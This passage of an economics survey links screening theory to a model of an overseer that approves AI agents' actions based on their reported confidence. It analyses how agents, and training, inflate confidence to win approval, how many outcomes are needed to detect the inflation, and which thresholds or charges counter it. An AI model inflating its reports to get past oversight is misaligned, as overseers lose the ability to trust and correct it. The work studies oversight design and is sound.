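Convex costs undermine the argument even without a constraint. If quality x costs x²/2, quality 0.5 costs 0.125, but a coin toss between quality 0 and quality 1 costs 0.25 on average. Intermediate quality is therefore cheaper than a lottery with the same expected quality, and profit is no longer linear.

With uniform tastes, the best single quality is 2/3 at a price of 4/9. The third of buyers with tastes above 2/3 buy it, and the seller makes 2/9 on each of them, or 2/27 per buyer in the market. The full menu earns 1/12, so the single item, which is a step, earns 8/9 of the maximum even though it isn't optimal. Adding a second item raises this share to 24/25, with qualities of 0.4 and 0.8 at prices of 0.24 and 0.56.

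### One-item menus beyond the linear case

One item can be optimal even when profit is not linear in quality. Sandmann (2023), in *When Are Single-Contract Menus Profit-Maximizing?*, shows that one item is optimal if surplus (a buyer's utility minus the cost of serving that buyer) is more concave in quality for higher types. This means that keener buyers are more averse to gambling on quality.

Suppose the seller offers a high and a low quality. The seller can replace the low quality with a lottery between the high quality and nothing, with the odds set so that less keen buyers like it just as much. Keener buyers like the lottery less than the low quality, so the seller can charge them more for the high quality. Both options now give some chance of getting the same good, so by the posted-price argument the seller can drop the lottery without losing revenue.

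Sandmann illustrates the condition with an airline. Suppose seats cost nothing to provide, a leisure traveler values economy class at 100 and business class at 160, and a business traveler values them at 400 and 500. The upgrade adds 60% to the leisure traveler's value but only 25% to the business traveler's. If the airline sells economy seats at 100, it can charge the business traveler at most 200 for business class, because he would gain 300 by flying economy instead.

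| Tickets on sale | Revenue with one leisure traveler per business traveler | Revenue with four |
|---|---|---|
| Economy at 100, business class at 200 | 300 | 600 |
| Business class at 160 | 320 | 800 |
| Business class at 500 | 500 | 500 |

Selling both classes is never best here, whatever the mix of travelers. But suppose business travelers valued the classes at 150 and 400, and leisure travelers at 100 and 110. With one traveler of each type, the airline would earn 450 by selling both classes and at most 400 by selling one.

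Sandmann's result extends a series of earlier ones. Stokey showed in 1979 that a seller with no unit costs gains nothing by lowering its price over time. Itoh showed in 1983 that offering several qualities strictly raises profit when marginal unit costs increase. In 1989, Salant found a broader class of cases that favor one item. Anderson and Dana argued in 2009 that one item is best if a better version raises surplus by a smaller percentage for higher types, given some regularity conditions and an outside option worth zero. Sandmann's condition depends on differences in surplus, so the outside option need not be worth zero.

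If surplus is concave in quality, as economists usually assume, Sandmann's condition can hold only if the same quality is efficient for every buyer. It therefore fails in Mussa and Rosen's model, where the efficient quality rises with the buyer's taste for quality. The condition is more plausible for data and software, which cost little to copy. Sandmann's example is Bloomberg, which sells no cheaper version of its financial terminal.

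Even so, offering a single item is not always optimal when copying is cheap. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, consider a seller who pays to develop its best version and can then copy or degrade it for free. In one of their examples, type t gets utility √q + tq from quality q, types are uniform between 0 and 1, and developing quality q costs q²/2. Their formulas give a best version of quality 0.65, compared with an efficient quality of 1. Buyers with types above 0.19 get this version, and the others get degraded ones, down to quality 0.25 for type 0. Even the least keen buyers value the first bit of quality highly, so the seller would rather sell them a degraded version than nothing.

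*Possibly Final Offers* agrees with Riley and Zeckhauser that a seller cannot gain by haggling with risk-neutral buyers, but finds that if the higher-value buyer is risk-averse, the seller can gain from an offer that may or may not be final.

### Tests in which the only prize is a pass

All these sellers can charge money, but *Screening Knowledge* (Dasgupta, 2023) studies a principal who can only pass or fail an agent. The agent wants to pass and privately holds a belief p that some statement is true. The principal wants to pass high-quality agents, and an agent's knowledge is evidence of quality. A test sets the probability of passing for each reported belief, both when the statement is true and when it is false.

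Dasgupta proves that an optimal test needs at most three options (true, false and, in some cases, unsure), even though the principal could reward every level of confidence differently. This holds for any distribution of beliefs and any preferences the principal has.

Dasgupta's proof treats the test as a selling problem. Quality corresponds to the difference between the agent's chance of passing if the statement is true and its chance if the statement is false, which must never fall as p rises. Price, with its sign reversed, corresponds to the chance of passing if the statement is false. Unlike prices, probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. These limits reduce to one extra linear constraint, which is why the optimal schedule may have two steps.

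If the test passes every correct answer and fails every wrong one, agents answer "true" when p is above 0.5. Suppose the principal wants the cut-off at 0.8. It can pass correct "true" answers only 25% of the time, so an agent with p = 0.8 has a 20% chance of passing with either answer. Or it can pass all correct answers and also 75% of wrong "false" answers, which gives that agent an 80% chance either way. The first method suits a principal who would fail everyone without a test, and the second suits one who would pass everyone. The first fails some confident agents who are right, and the second passes some agents who are wrong.

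An "unsure" option that passes 60% of the time would attract agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6. This option can be optimal when good and bad agents are about equally likely to learn nothing, so that a middling belief reveals little about quality. It cannot be optimal under a condition similar to Myerson's regularity, but Dasgupta argues that this condition fails in many natural settings. If the principal can also choose the question, the plain true-or-false test is always optimal.

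In *Screening Knowledge with Verifiable Evidence*, Dasgupta and Xia (2025) let the agent support its answer with evidence, which it can hide but not invent. An agent with evidence on both sides may want to hide some to appear more certain. In a symmetric setting, the optimal test fails agents who show too little evidence, passes those who show enough whatever their answer, and passes those in between only if they answer correctly. If no amount of evidence would make the principal want to pass an agent regardless of its answer, Dasgupta and Xia find that only the minimum requirement remains. For some intermediate preferences, the optimal test ignores the evidence.

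These tests work because the principal checks the answer before deciding whether to pass the agent. But an overseer has to decide whether to approve an action before it knows whether the action will succeed, so it cannot make approval depend on whether the agent is right.

### Two questions to ask about approval

The first thing for an overseer to check is whether its gain is linear in the probability of approval. It is linear in Lovén and Tarkoma's running example, where a 50% chance of approval brings exactly half the gain or loss of certain approval. The best schedule is therefore first-best screening, with a single cut-off at 0.4. The gain from approving an agent rises with its type, so a limit on the number of approvals would raise the cut-off without adding a second step.

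The other check is whether anything penalizes or rewards intermediate treatment. A fixed penalty for each action whose approval is left to chance would strengthen the case for a cut-off. But permission may come in degrees, as when an agent may release a change to a tenth of users first. If this limited release brings more than a tenth of the benefit of a full one, after allowing for the risk, permission behaves like product quality in Mussa and Rosen's model, and a graded scheme may be better. Both checks concern how likely each type should be to get approval, whereas the approval rule responds to reports.

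## Why an approval rule distorts the report it reads

An agent chooses its report knowing the approval rule, so the rule itself affects what the overseer reads.

### Why a small exaggeration pays

Suppose the overseer approves each action with a probability equal to the report, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent. A type-0.5 agent that reports 0.51 loses 0.01² = 0.0001 of Brier score. Its chance of approval rises by 0.01, a gain of 0.0009, which is nine times the loss. The loss grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain grows only in proportion to it. The agent does best by reporting 0.545, because any further increase would lose more than it gained.

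The same reasoning applies to any smooth approval rule and nearly any strictly proper score. If the agent raises its report slightly, its misreporting cost D(p, r) changes at the rate G″(r)·(r − p), where G″ is the curvature of G. At r = p this rate is zero, so the first small step away from the truth costs almost nothing. The agent keeps going until the cost of another step equals the gain in approval:

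G″(r)·(r − p) = (γ/β)·q′(r)

Here q′ is the slope of the approval rule. If the price of approval is small, r stays close to p, and the formula becomes

inflation ≈ (γ/β)·q′(p) / G″(p)

The agent thus exaggerates in proportion to the steepness of the rule at its belief and to γ/β, the weight it puts on approval relative to its score. It exaggerates less when the score is more sharply curved. Lovén and Tarkoma also calculate that exaggerating lowers the agent's expected score by approximately (γ/β)²·q′(p)² / 2G″(p). Halving γ/β therefore halves the exaggeration and cuts the lost score to a quarter. In the example, the agent loses only 0.002, less than 1% of the 0.25 that an agent with a belief of 0.5 expects to lose from its own uncertainty.

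The Brier score has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so a rule with constant slope inflates all reports equally. The logarithmic score has a curvature of 1/(p(1 − p)), so a type-0.5 agent exaggerates nearly three times as much as a type-0.9 agent. Lovén and colleagues point out that the formula fails where the curvature is zero. Their example is G(p) = (p − ½)⁴, which is strictly convex but has no curvature at ½. The inflation there grows with the cube root of the marginal reward for a higher report. With a marginal reward of 0.09, a type-0.5 agent would report about 0.70.

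The formula also misses cases where an agent gains from a large exaggeration. Suppose the probability of approval follows a logistic curve that rises from 12% at a report of 0.56 to 88% at 0.64. The curve is almost flat at 0.4, so the formula predicts that an agent whose true confidence is 0.4 will exaggerate by only about 0.0001. But the agent does better by reporting 0.64, which brings a penalty of 0.058 and approval worth 0.079.

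The argument matters even if a language model calculates none of this, because Lovén and colleagues treat the agent's choice as shorthand for what training rewards. They prove that, under the Brier score, policy-gradient training does not come to rest at truthful reporting if approval has any weight in the reward. The proof covers models whose reports are distributed symmetrically around a central value, with thin tails. For some asymmetric distributions, training can come to rest exactly at the truth.

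### A constant, a line and a step

Under the Brier score, three simple rules distort reports very differently. The table shows what four types report when the price of approval is 0.09.

| Type | Constant rule | Approval probability equal to report | Step at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.245 | 0.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.395 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.845 | 0.8 |

An overseer that approves, say, 30% of requests at random gets true reports, because no report improves the agent's chances of approval. But then the overseer doesn't use the reports.

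The linear rule adds 0.045 to every report, except that agents whose belief is above 0.955 report 1. An overseer that knows how much approval is worth to the agent can subtract 0.045 to recover the agent's belief. Lovén and Tarkoma note that it could also publish the constant so that other readers can correct the reports. Under the logarithmic score, the correction depends on the report r, but the overseer can still recover the belief as r − 0.09·r(1 − r).

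The overseer can read these beliefs, but acting on them would change what agents report. Suppose it began to approve every action whose corrected report was at least 0.4. That would be a step rule with its threshold at a report of 0.445. Every type above 0.145 would then report at least 0.445, and the overseer would approve them all.

Under a step rule with a threshold of 0.6, every agent whose type is between 0.3 and 0.6 reports 0.6. An agent of type 0.29 would have to exaggerate by 0.31, which would lower its payoff by 0.096, more than approval would raise it. Types above 0.6 already qualify and report truthfully. The first-order condition doesn't capture any of this inflation, because a step rule has no slope on either side of its threshold.

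If types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 30% of agents misreport under this step. The average inflation across all agents is 0.045, almost the same as under the linear rule. But the average loss of score is 0.009, compared with 0.002 under the linear rule, because a few large exaggerations lower the score more than many small ones. A report of 0.6 may come from any type between 0.3 and 0.6, so no correction can recover the belief behind it.

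### Why the best rule is never a straight line

Only a constant rule leaves every report true. Under the Brier score, a type-p agent tells the truth only if the extra approval it could get by reporting r is worth no more than (r − p)². With a price of 0.09, that means

q(r) − q(p) ≤ (r − p)² / 0.09

If the range from 0 to 1 is divided into 1,000 equal steps, the probability of approval can rise by at most 0.000011 over each step, or 0.011 in all. With a million steps, the limit on the total rise falls to 0.000011, and it approaches zero as the number of steps grows. The probability of approval therefore cannot rise at all, and by the same argument it cannot fall. An overseer that uses the reports at all must therefore accept some misreporting.

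A linear rule's distortion is easy to undo, but the rule sorts agents badly. If the overseer approves with a probability equal to the report, it approves type 0.39 with probability 0.435 and type 0.41 with probability 0.455, whereas first-best screening would refuse the first and approve the second. No other linear rule does better in the running example. It yields a gain of 0.137 per agent, compared with 0.10 for approving everyone and 0.18 for first-best screening.

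Lovén and colleagues prove for the Brier score that no linear approval rule can achieve first-best screening. Their proof relies on the constant shift. If reports are beliefs plus a constant, approval that is linear in the report is also linear in the belief, except at the ends of the range, so it can't jump at the break-even probability as first-best screening requires.

The later version of Lovén and Tarkoma's paper uses a different argument to extend the result to every strictly proper score. Suppose a report of 0.3 carried some chance of approval. A type-0.3 agent could then get that chance by telling the truth, without losing any expected score, so the overseer would sometimes approve an agent it should refuse. First-best screening therefore requires zero approval for every report between 0 and 0.4. A straight-line approval rule that is zero over that whole range is zero everywhere,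 so the overseer would approve no agents.

They derive their non-affinity theorem from this: under two conditions, the approval rule that maximizes the overseer's welfare is never affine (a straight line, flat or sloping). First, some types must lie below the break-even probability and others above it. Second, the price of approval must not exceed the misreporting cost of a break-even agent that claims certainty. This cost is 0.6² = 0.36 in the running example, well above the price of 0.09. It is infinite under the logarithmic score, so the second condition always holds there.

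When the price is within the limit, some rule achieves first-best screening, so any rule that doesn't is suboptimal. Above the limit, linear rules still fall short of first-best screening, but the theorem no longer shows that a better rule exists.

This is the "endogeneity" in the paper's title. The overseer's own best rule gives agents their reason to misreport their confidence, and subtracting a constant from the reports can't correct the resulting distortion.

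The overseer can still approve exactly the right agents, even though many of them misreport, if it sets the threshold at the reserve report, 0.7. Every type between 0.4 and 0.7 then reports 0.7, while a type below 0.4 would lose more score by exaggerating that far than approval is worth. If the overseer instead takes reports at face value and sets the threshold at 0.4, it approves every type above 0.1 and gains 0.135, slightly less than with the linear rule, because this threshold is too low.

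### Experts with a stake in the decision

Human experts also face a conflict between accuracy and influence. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will rent a banquet hall for a ceremony if the chance of rain is above some threshold, and otherwise hold it in the town park. She asks a weather forecaster who is related to the hall's owner. If he believes the chance of rain is just below the threshold, he has a reason to exaggerate it, just as an agent facing a step rule has a reason to exaggerate its confidence when it falls just short.

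Boutilier's remedy is to change the payment so that the mayor pays the forecaster a proper score minus whatever he gains from her decision. His only remaining incentive is then to be accurate. Boutilier proves that only payments of this form make honesty optimal for every belief.

The mayor needs to know how much the forecaster gains. If she knows each of his possible gains only to within a range of width δ, he may profit from a false forecast, but by no more than 2δ. He is most tempted to misreport near the threshold, where she is almost indifferent between the park and the hall, so a wrong choice does her little harm. Boutilier also considers what happens if she pays an ordinary proper score and keeps her threshold secret, or makes her choice partly random. Both approaches weaken his temptation but don't remove it.

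Lovén and Tarkoma use Boutilier's model of the expert but not the remedy, because their overseer cannot charge for approval. Instead, the overseer chooses the decision rule, which Boutilier treats as fixed.

A related problem arises even when experts don't care what the decision maker does. In 1999 Hanson proposed decision markets, in which experts forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks one, and only the forecasts for that option count. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that such a market can reward false forecasts. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks the chance for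 solar is only 1/3.

If the expert reports only his correction to the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and he earns nothing because he has not improved the wind forecast. If he also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and his correction earns him an expected 2/9 under a quadratic score.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can guarantee honest forecasts only if the company gives every option some chance of being chosen. The company can then restore honesty by dividing the expert's score by the probability it had given the chosen option. If it chooses solar only 5% of the time, it multiplies the score for solar by 20. The expert's correction is then worth 2/9 on average however unlikely solar is to be chosen, and a false claim about wind can only lower his average score. Chen and colleagues compare the company to an overworked teaching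 assistant who has time to grade only one question per student. Students will prepare for all the questions if each might be graded and the less likely ones count for more. However, the company must sometimes choose the option that looks worse, although it can make this as rare as it likes.

Rescaling scores doesn't fix the distortion when an agent values approval itself. The experts in Chen and colleagues' model care only about their scores, so the company can rescale those scores to cancel its decision's effect on the experts. In Lovén and colleagues' model, the agent already receives a score on every task, so the score doesn't need this correction. The agent's incentive to misreport comes from the permission to act, which the overseer cannot rescale in the same way.

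Suppose the overseer randomizes, approving 95% of actions with reports of at least 0.6 and 5% of the rest. Reaching the threshold now raises an agent's chance of approval by 0.9, which is worth 0.081 to the agent, so agents will exaggerate by up to 0.285 instead of 0.3. The incentive to exaggerate disappears only if the overseer approves both groups equally often, but then the overseer is no longer using the reports to screen actions.

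*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) gives one theorem that covers both Myerson's truthful mechanisms and the scoring rules of Boutilier and of Chen and colleagues. On a graph of expected payoff against belief, each possible report is a straight line. Truth is optimal when all these lines lie on or below a single convex curve and each touches it at the belief it reports. An approval rule raises each line by the value of the approval that the report brings. If it raises some lines more than others, a false report will have the highest expected payoff at some beliefs. Boutilier's deduction cancels the increase for every line.

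### Catching an inflated report

An overseer could try to catch exaggeration by comparing reports with outcomes. Lovén and colleagues analyze a simple test for an agent that always states the same confidence and may be inflating it by a given amount d. The overseer records the success rate over K actions and checks whether it is closer to the stated confidence or to that confidence minus d. Whether or not the agent is exaggerating, the chance of a wrong conclusion is at most e^(−Kd²/2), so about 6/d² outcomes are enough to keep it below 5%.

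| Inflation | Outcomes that are enough |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67 |
| 0.045 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01 | about 60,000 |

No other test of the outcomes can do fundamentally better, because the number of outcomes needed still grows at least in proportion to 1/d², where d is the inflation in reported confidence. Under a linear rule, halving the weight on approval therefore halves the inflation but quadruples the number of outcomes needed to detect it.

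Claims of certainty are easier to check, since a single failure disproves them. If an agent with a true success rate of 0.955 always reports 1, the overseer has a 95% chance of seeing a failure within 65 tasks. Near certainty, the number of outcomes needed grows only in proportion to 1/d, where d is the gap between the reported and true success rates.

A step rule also makes reports bunch at the threshold. With the threshold at 0.6 and evenly spread types, 30% of agents report exactly 0.6. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that truthful reports would not pile up on one number if beliefs vary smoothly. An overseer that knows how beliefs are distributed can therefore tell that some agents are misreporting before it sees any outcomes, but it cannot tell a type-0.3 agent from a type-0.59 agent.

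In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, detecting exaggeration changes nothing by itself, because the overseer cannot punish the agent. They suggest that a credible threat to withdraw an agent's autonomy would reduce exaggeration by making approval worth less to the agent, but they do not solve the repeated version of the problem.

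## Why the threshold avoids the losses of classical screening

With a threshold of 0.7, the overseer in the running example approves exactly the agents it would approve if it could see their beliefs. In Mussa and Rosen's model, by contrast, the seller's best menu wastes a quarter of the value that trade could create when tastes are evenly spread. The seller also has to know how common each taste is to design that menu, while the overseer doesn't need to know how common each belief is.

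### How the two problems differ

Both designers face someone with one hidden trait, and both commit to a scheme in advance. They differ in other ways:

| | Seller | Overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Profit | Correct approvals |
| Value of the prize | Higher for higher types | The same for every type |
| What deters one type from imitating another | The price | The expected loss of score |
| What the designer learns later | Nothing about the buyer's taste | Whether the action succeeded |
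| The other party's gains | Reduce the designer's profit | Cost the designer nothing |

The overseer could not separate the agents with a price alone. Every agent in the example values approval at 0.09, whatever its chance of success, so all of them would buy it at 0.08 and none would at 0.10. A price works for the seller because buyers who want the product more will pay more. The agents differ only in what they expect to happen if they act, so the overseer can separate them only with a payment that depends on the outcome, such as a score.

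### Where the seller's losses come from

If the seller sold every quality at cost, as a competitive market would, each buyer would choose the efficient quality, whatever the other buyers were like.

The waste arises because the seller degrades the cheaper grades to keep the buyers' gains for itself, by an amount that depends on how many keen buyers there are. Lovén and Tarkoma point to the same trade-off in Laffont and Tirole's theory of regulation, where the regulator must accept less than the first best because the firm has private information.

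When payments can depend on success or failure, this link disappears. The designer can choose how much more a confident agent earns than a doubtful one, separately from whom it approves. Even an overseer that wanted the agents' money could use this, by charging 0.0831 for approval if the action succeeds and 0.0931 if it fails. An agent of type 0.31 would expect to pay exactly 0.09, and only higher types would ask for approval. The overseer would want this cut-off because the charge offsets an expected loss of up to 0.09 on the action. It would collect nearly everything that approval is worth to the agents, and the cut-off would not depend on how types are distributed. The side-bet in Myerson's example of correlated values is the same device.

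Lovén and Tarkoma study an overseer who cannot set charges or bets because the score is fixed. They say there is no loss because the score makes the penalty for pretending known. That is only part of the explanation, since the overseer must also not mind the penalty.

If the overseer counts any score that agents lose by exaggerating as its own loss, point for point, it again needs to know the distribution of types, and it may do best to make some wrong decisions. Suppose 80% of agents have types below 0.5, as in the ironing example. With the threshold at 0.7, every decision is correct, but agents lose 0.0112 of score on average. If the overseer raises the threshold to 0.745, it wrongly refuses the types between 0.4 and 0.445, but fewer agents exaggerate, and the total loss falls to 0.0101. If types were evenly spread, the best threshold would still be 0.7.

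### Why nothing needs ironing

An overseer that cares only about its decisions gains p − 0.4 from approving an agent, and this gain rises with p under every distribution. The seller's virtual value also subtracts the profit left to higher types, and this subtraction can make the virtual value fall as type rises. The overseer's gain has no such term, so its preferred schedule never falls, and it needs neither ironing nor Myerson's regularity condition.

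Moving from evenly spread types to the distribution in the ironing example lowers the best price for a single costless object from 0.5 to 0.3125, but the overseer's threshold stays at 0.7. The overseer's gain from screening falls from 0.18 to 0.078 per agent because fewer agents deserve approval. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the reserve report depends only on the score, the break-even probability and the price of approval. The same is true of the critical slope, which is how steep a continuous rule must be at some report to achieve first-best screening.

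Agents still bunch under the threshold, since every type between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. But the overseer wants to approve all of them, whereas a seller who uses ironing has to sell the same quality to bunched buyers when it would rather sell them different ones.

### Is the reserve report a reserve price?

The first version of Lovén and Tarkoma's paper called the threshold a "reserve price" for approval and said that the mechanism parallels Myerson's. The parallel partly holds, because the seller and the overseer each commit to a number in advance and set it above their own point of indifference. A seller whose object costs nothing sets a price of 0.5, and an overseer with a break-even probability of 0.4 sets the threshold at 0.7.

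The gap between the two numbers has opposite effects in the two cases, however. Myerson's reserve price excludes buyers with values between 0 and 0.5, whom an efficient seller would serve because they value the object more than the seller does. The reserve report only offsets exaggeration, since agents with types between 0.4 and 0.7 exaggerate and get approved. If approval became worth 0.16 to the agent instead of 0.09, the threshold would rise to 0.8, but the overseer would approve the same agents.

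The later version keeps the word "reserve" but explains this contrast. Myerson's reserve balances the extra profit from a higher price against the buyers it drives away, so it depends on how many buyers fall on either side of that price. The reserve report depends on when one type, the break-even agent, is indifferent between telling the truth and exaggerating.

The seller and the overseer also face different temptations to break their commitments. A seller who finds no buyer at a price of 0.5 would like to try a lower price. An overseer that receives a report of 0.7 knows that the type is between 0.4 and 0.7, so approving is in its interest, as is refusing a report below 0.4. Only a report such as 0.5, which no agent should send, might tempt it to break the rule. If agents expected it to approve a report of 0.5, every type above 0.2 would report at least 0.5. Lovén and Tarkoma note that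 their formula for the reserve requires the overseer to move first.

Commitment matters more when a test takes time. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study a principal who tests an agent on probation and cannot commit to what she will do later. A bad agent can spend resources to fake good evidence, and the need to deter faking limits how intensively she can test. She ends up either deciding correctly after a delay that lowers payoffs or deciding at once and risking a mistake. If she could commit, she would keep the test constant throughout the probation.

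### What a charge for approval would buy

Lovén and Tarkoma also work out what the overseer could do if it could make any payment that depends on the report and the outcome, and if these payments did not count as a gain or loss to it. Let x(r) be the probability of approval after a report r, and let ω be 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails. They prove that a mechanism is incentive compatible, meaning that truth is each type's best choice, exactly when the payment has the form

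payment = Ψ(r) + Ψ′(r)·(ω − r) − γ·x(r)

for some convex curve Ψ. (Where the curve has a corner, Ψ′ can be any slope between those on either side.) The first two terms are a proper score. The last is a charge equal to the value of the approval that the report brings, which is Boutilier's deduction applied to permission to act. With the charge in place, the overseer can choose any approval rule together with any proper score.

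In the running example, the overseer could keep the Brier score, deduct 0.09 for each approval and set the threshold at 0.4. The deduction equals what approval is worth to the agent, so an agent of type 0.35 that reported 0.4 would gain nothing from approval and lose 0.0025 of score for misreporting. It would therefore report its true type. The table compares this rule with the threshold at 0.7. Amounts are averages per agent when types are evenly spread.

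| | Threshold 0.7, no charge | Threshold 0.4, charge 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Types approved | Above 0.4 | Above 0.4 |
| Overseer's gain from its decisions | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Agents that misreport | 30% | None |
| Score lost by exaggerating | 0.009 | 0 |
| Charges paid | 0 | 0.054 |

The charge makes every report true but doesn't improve any decision, so an overseer that uses the reports only to approve or refuse gains nothing from it. The charge also leaves agents worse off by 0.045 on average, because they lose 0.054 to it and avoid a loss of only 0.009.

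Lovén and Tarkoma's overseer has a fixed score and cannot charge for approval. Only the second restriction prevents honest reporting, because honest reporting is possible with any strictly proper score if the overseer can charge for approval.

This is consistent with the revelation principle, by which any outcome of a mechanism is also the outcome of some truthful one, but only because the principle allows the payments to change. Suppose a program takes the agent's stated belief and submits whatever report would be best for an agent with that belief. If an agent of type 0.5 states 0.5, the program submits 0.7, and the agent scores −0.09 if the action succeeds and −0.49 if it fails. Stating its true belief is now optimal, although stating 0.6 would bring the same result. But the Brier score for a report of 0.5 is −0.25 either way, so the agent no longer receives the Brier score for the belief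 it stated.

Lovén and Tarkoma doubt that an overseer could collect the charge, because an AI agent has no budget and its training has already fixed its rewards. A developer could instead deduct the charge from the reward during training, but would need to know how much the agent values approval.

### A single bet is enough

If the overseer can make payments, it does not need a reported probability at all. As a calculation, suppose an agent that wants approval must accept a bet that pays 0.51 if the action succeeds and costs 0.49 if it fails. Approval is worth 0.09, so an agent of type p that asks for it expects

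0.51p − 0.49(1 − p) + 0.09 = p − 0.4

An agent that does not ask gets nothing, so exactly the types above 0.4 ask. The overseer approves them all and achieves first-best screening.

The bet combines a stepped score with the charge for approval. Without the charge, it would pay 0.6 for a success and −0.4 for a failure, matching the overseer's gain from approving a good action and loss from approving a bad one. The charge lowers both payoffs by 0.09. In the general formula, Ψ is zero for p up to 0.4 and p − 0.4 above that. Payment and approval both change at a single point, so first-best screening requires neither a smooth score nor a smooth approval rule.

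The bet also spares the overseer from having to score refused actions, which may never happen. Lovén and colleagues' version of the model requires those scores. With the bet, every agent that asks to act is allowed to, and agents that don't ask need no score.

The overseer can make the bet cheaper without moving the cut-off. If the bet pays an agent 0.09 for a success and costs it 0.21 for a failure, the agent expects 0.3 × (p − 0.4), including the value of approval. The same types therefore ask. If types are evenly spread, this bet costs the overseer nothing on average. With other distributions the overseer could make or lose money, but its decisions would be the same.

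This would work less well if the agent also had to put effort into preparing the action. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, study an agent who works on a project and then receives a private signal of how likely it is to succeed. They show that the principal can learn the signal at no extra cost only if she never uses it to intervene in a way that affects the outcome. Intervention weakens the connection between the agent's effort and the result, which reduces the agent's incentive to work. Refusing a doubtful action is such an intervention, but Lovén and Tarkoma's model does not include effort.

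### Tests that good candidates must cheat to pass

Economists had studied rules that make use of the fact that lying lowers the liar's payoff before anyone applied the idea to AI agents. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Skreta and Perez-Richet (2021) consider a candidate who wants approval and can falsify what a test measures, as carmakers did with emissions tests. In one of their examples, approving a candidate is worth −3, 1 or 3 to the examiner. Each unit by which the candidate falsifies this value lowers the candidate's payoff by a fifth of what they gain from approval.

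If the examiner passes everyone who appears to be worth 1 or 3, a candidate worth −3 will pay 0.8 of the prize to appear to be worth 1. If she passes only those who appear to be worth 3, he would have to pay 1.2 times the prize, so he doesn't try. The candidate worth 1 pays 0.4 of the prize to appear to be worth 3, and passes. Every decision is then correct, but only because the candidate worth 1 cheats. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) calls this "productive falsification".

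Skreta and Perez-Richet find that, with a continuous range of types, the examiner can make every decision correctly if the break-even candidate's cost of posing as the best possible candidate is at least the value of passing. The pass mark is the point where that candidate's cost of lying equals the value of passing, just as it does at the reserve report. Their result therefore closely anticipates the step rule of Lovén and Tarkoma, in whose model the cost of lying comes from a scoring rule.

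Skreta and Perez-Richet present their test in a graded form, in which the chance of passing rises to 1 at the pass mark, and note that a lower chance below the mark would also work. They say that in this case the test remains optimal without their assumptions about how costs rise, which is true of the step but not of the graded form when the cost is the squared size of the lie. In the running example, their formula would approve a report r between 0.4 and 0.7 with probability 1 − (0.7 − r)²/0.09. An agent of type 0.39 would report 0.545 and win approval 73% of the time. The ramp, a gradual rule that approves such a report with probability (r − 0.4)²/0.09, avoids this. The chance of approval it gives is worth only what the lie costs the break-even agent, and the same lie costs lower types more. The ramp is steepest just below 0.7, where its slope reaches the critical slope, 6.67.

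The two papers also judge the outcome differently. Skreta and Perez-Richet call the outcome inefficient even when every decision is correct, because good candidates spend resources on cheating. They add that tolerating this cheating may encourage more elsewhere.

### When lying is too cheap to deter

If agents lose little by lying, the best rule may leave some approvals to chance. Suppose all agents are either good or bad, and a bad agent that pretends to be good suffers a loss equal to 70% of the value of approval. If the average agent is not worth approving, Skreta and Perez-Richet's best test passes good agents 70% of the time and bad agents never. If it passed good agents more often, bad agents would gain by pretending. If the average agent is worth approving, the best test passes all the good agents and 30% of the bad ones, by the same calculation. The best rule therefore depends on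 the distribution of types again.

With a continuous range of types, the chance of approval can also be graded. Suppose types are evenly spread, the break-even probability is 0.4, and the cost of lying is proportional to the size of the lie, at an eighth of the prize for every 0.1. A break-even agent can then claim certainty at a cost of three quarters of the prize, so no threshold keeps out every bad agent. Even with the threshold at 1, every type above 0.2 gets approved, and the overseer loses 0.02 per agent compared with first-best screening.

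By Skreta and Perez-Richet's formula, the overseer should always approve a report of 1 and should approve reports between 0.2 and 0.4 with a probability that rises from 0 to 0.25. An agent of type 0.3 then has a 12.5% chance of approval if it tells the truth, which equals what it would gain by claiming certainty, so it has no reason to lie. Agents above 0.4 claim certainty and get approved, and the loss falls to 0.0017.

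Seeing how much agents falsify would also help the examiner, even if falsifying were free. With two types of agent, Skreta and Perez-Richet's best test then has one failing grade and a continuous range of passing grades. The more the bad agents falsify, the more of the passing grades lose their value as evidence and stop leading to approval. Falsifying more therefore doesn't benefit an agent, and the examiner gets at least half of what she would get with full information.

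### Why some rules are graded

A designer may also choose a graded rule so that no one is tempted to lie. Skreta and Perez-Richet show that the chance of passing can then rise only as fast as the penalty for lying allows. If each extra unit of exaggeration adds at least a fixed penalty, the chance can rise steadily and the test is informative. If the penalty is the square of the lie's size, as under the Brier score, the best test that tempts no one to cheat gives the examiner no information.

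Lovén and Tarkoma note in a marketplace example that a penalty proportional to the size of each falsification can keep an operator honest. A score based only on success or failure cannot penalize small lies in this way for every possible belief.

In other models the rule is graded because the decision is a matter of degree. In *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, Lacker and Weinberg (1989) study a risk-neutral party who insures a risk-averse one, whose endowment is uncertain and who can falsify it at a cost. The best contract that leads to no falsification is flat over the lowest endowments and then rises by less than one for one. A single step would be a poor contract because sharing risk requires different payments for different endowments. Lacker and Weinberg also find that the best contract overall may involve falsification, though not at the highest endowments.

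Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1995), in *Costly Distortion of Information in Agency Problems*, find a different reason to tolerate lying. Their principal could write a contract under which the agent never falsifies, but might have to leave the agent too much profit. Allowing some falsification wastes resources but reduces that profit. This trade-off arises because the agent's profit comes at the principal's expense. Lovén and Tarkoma's overseer tolerates lying because it cannot charge for approval.

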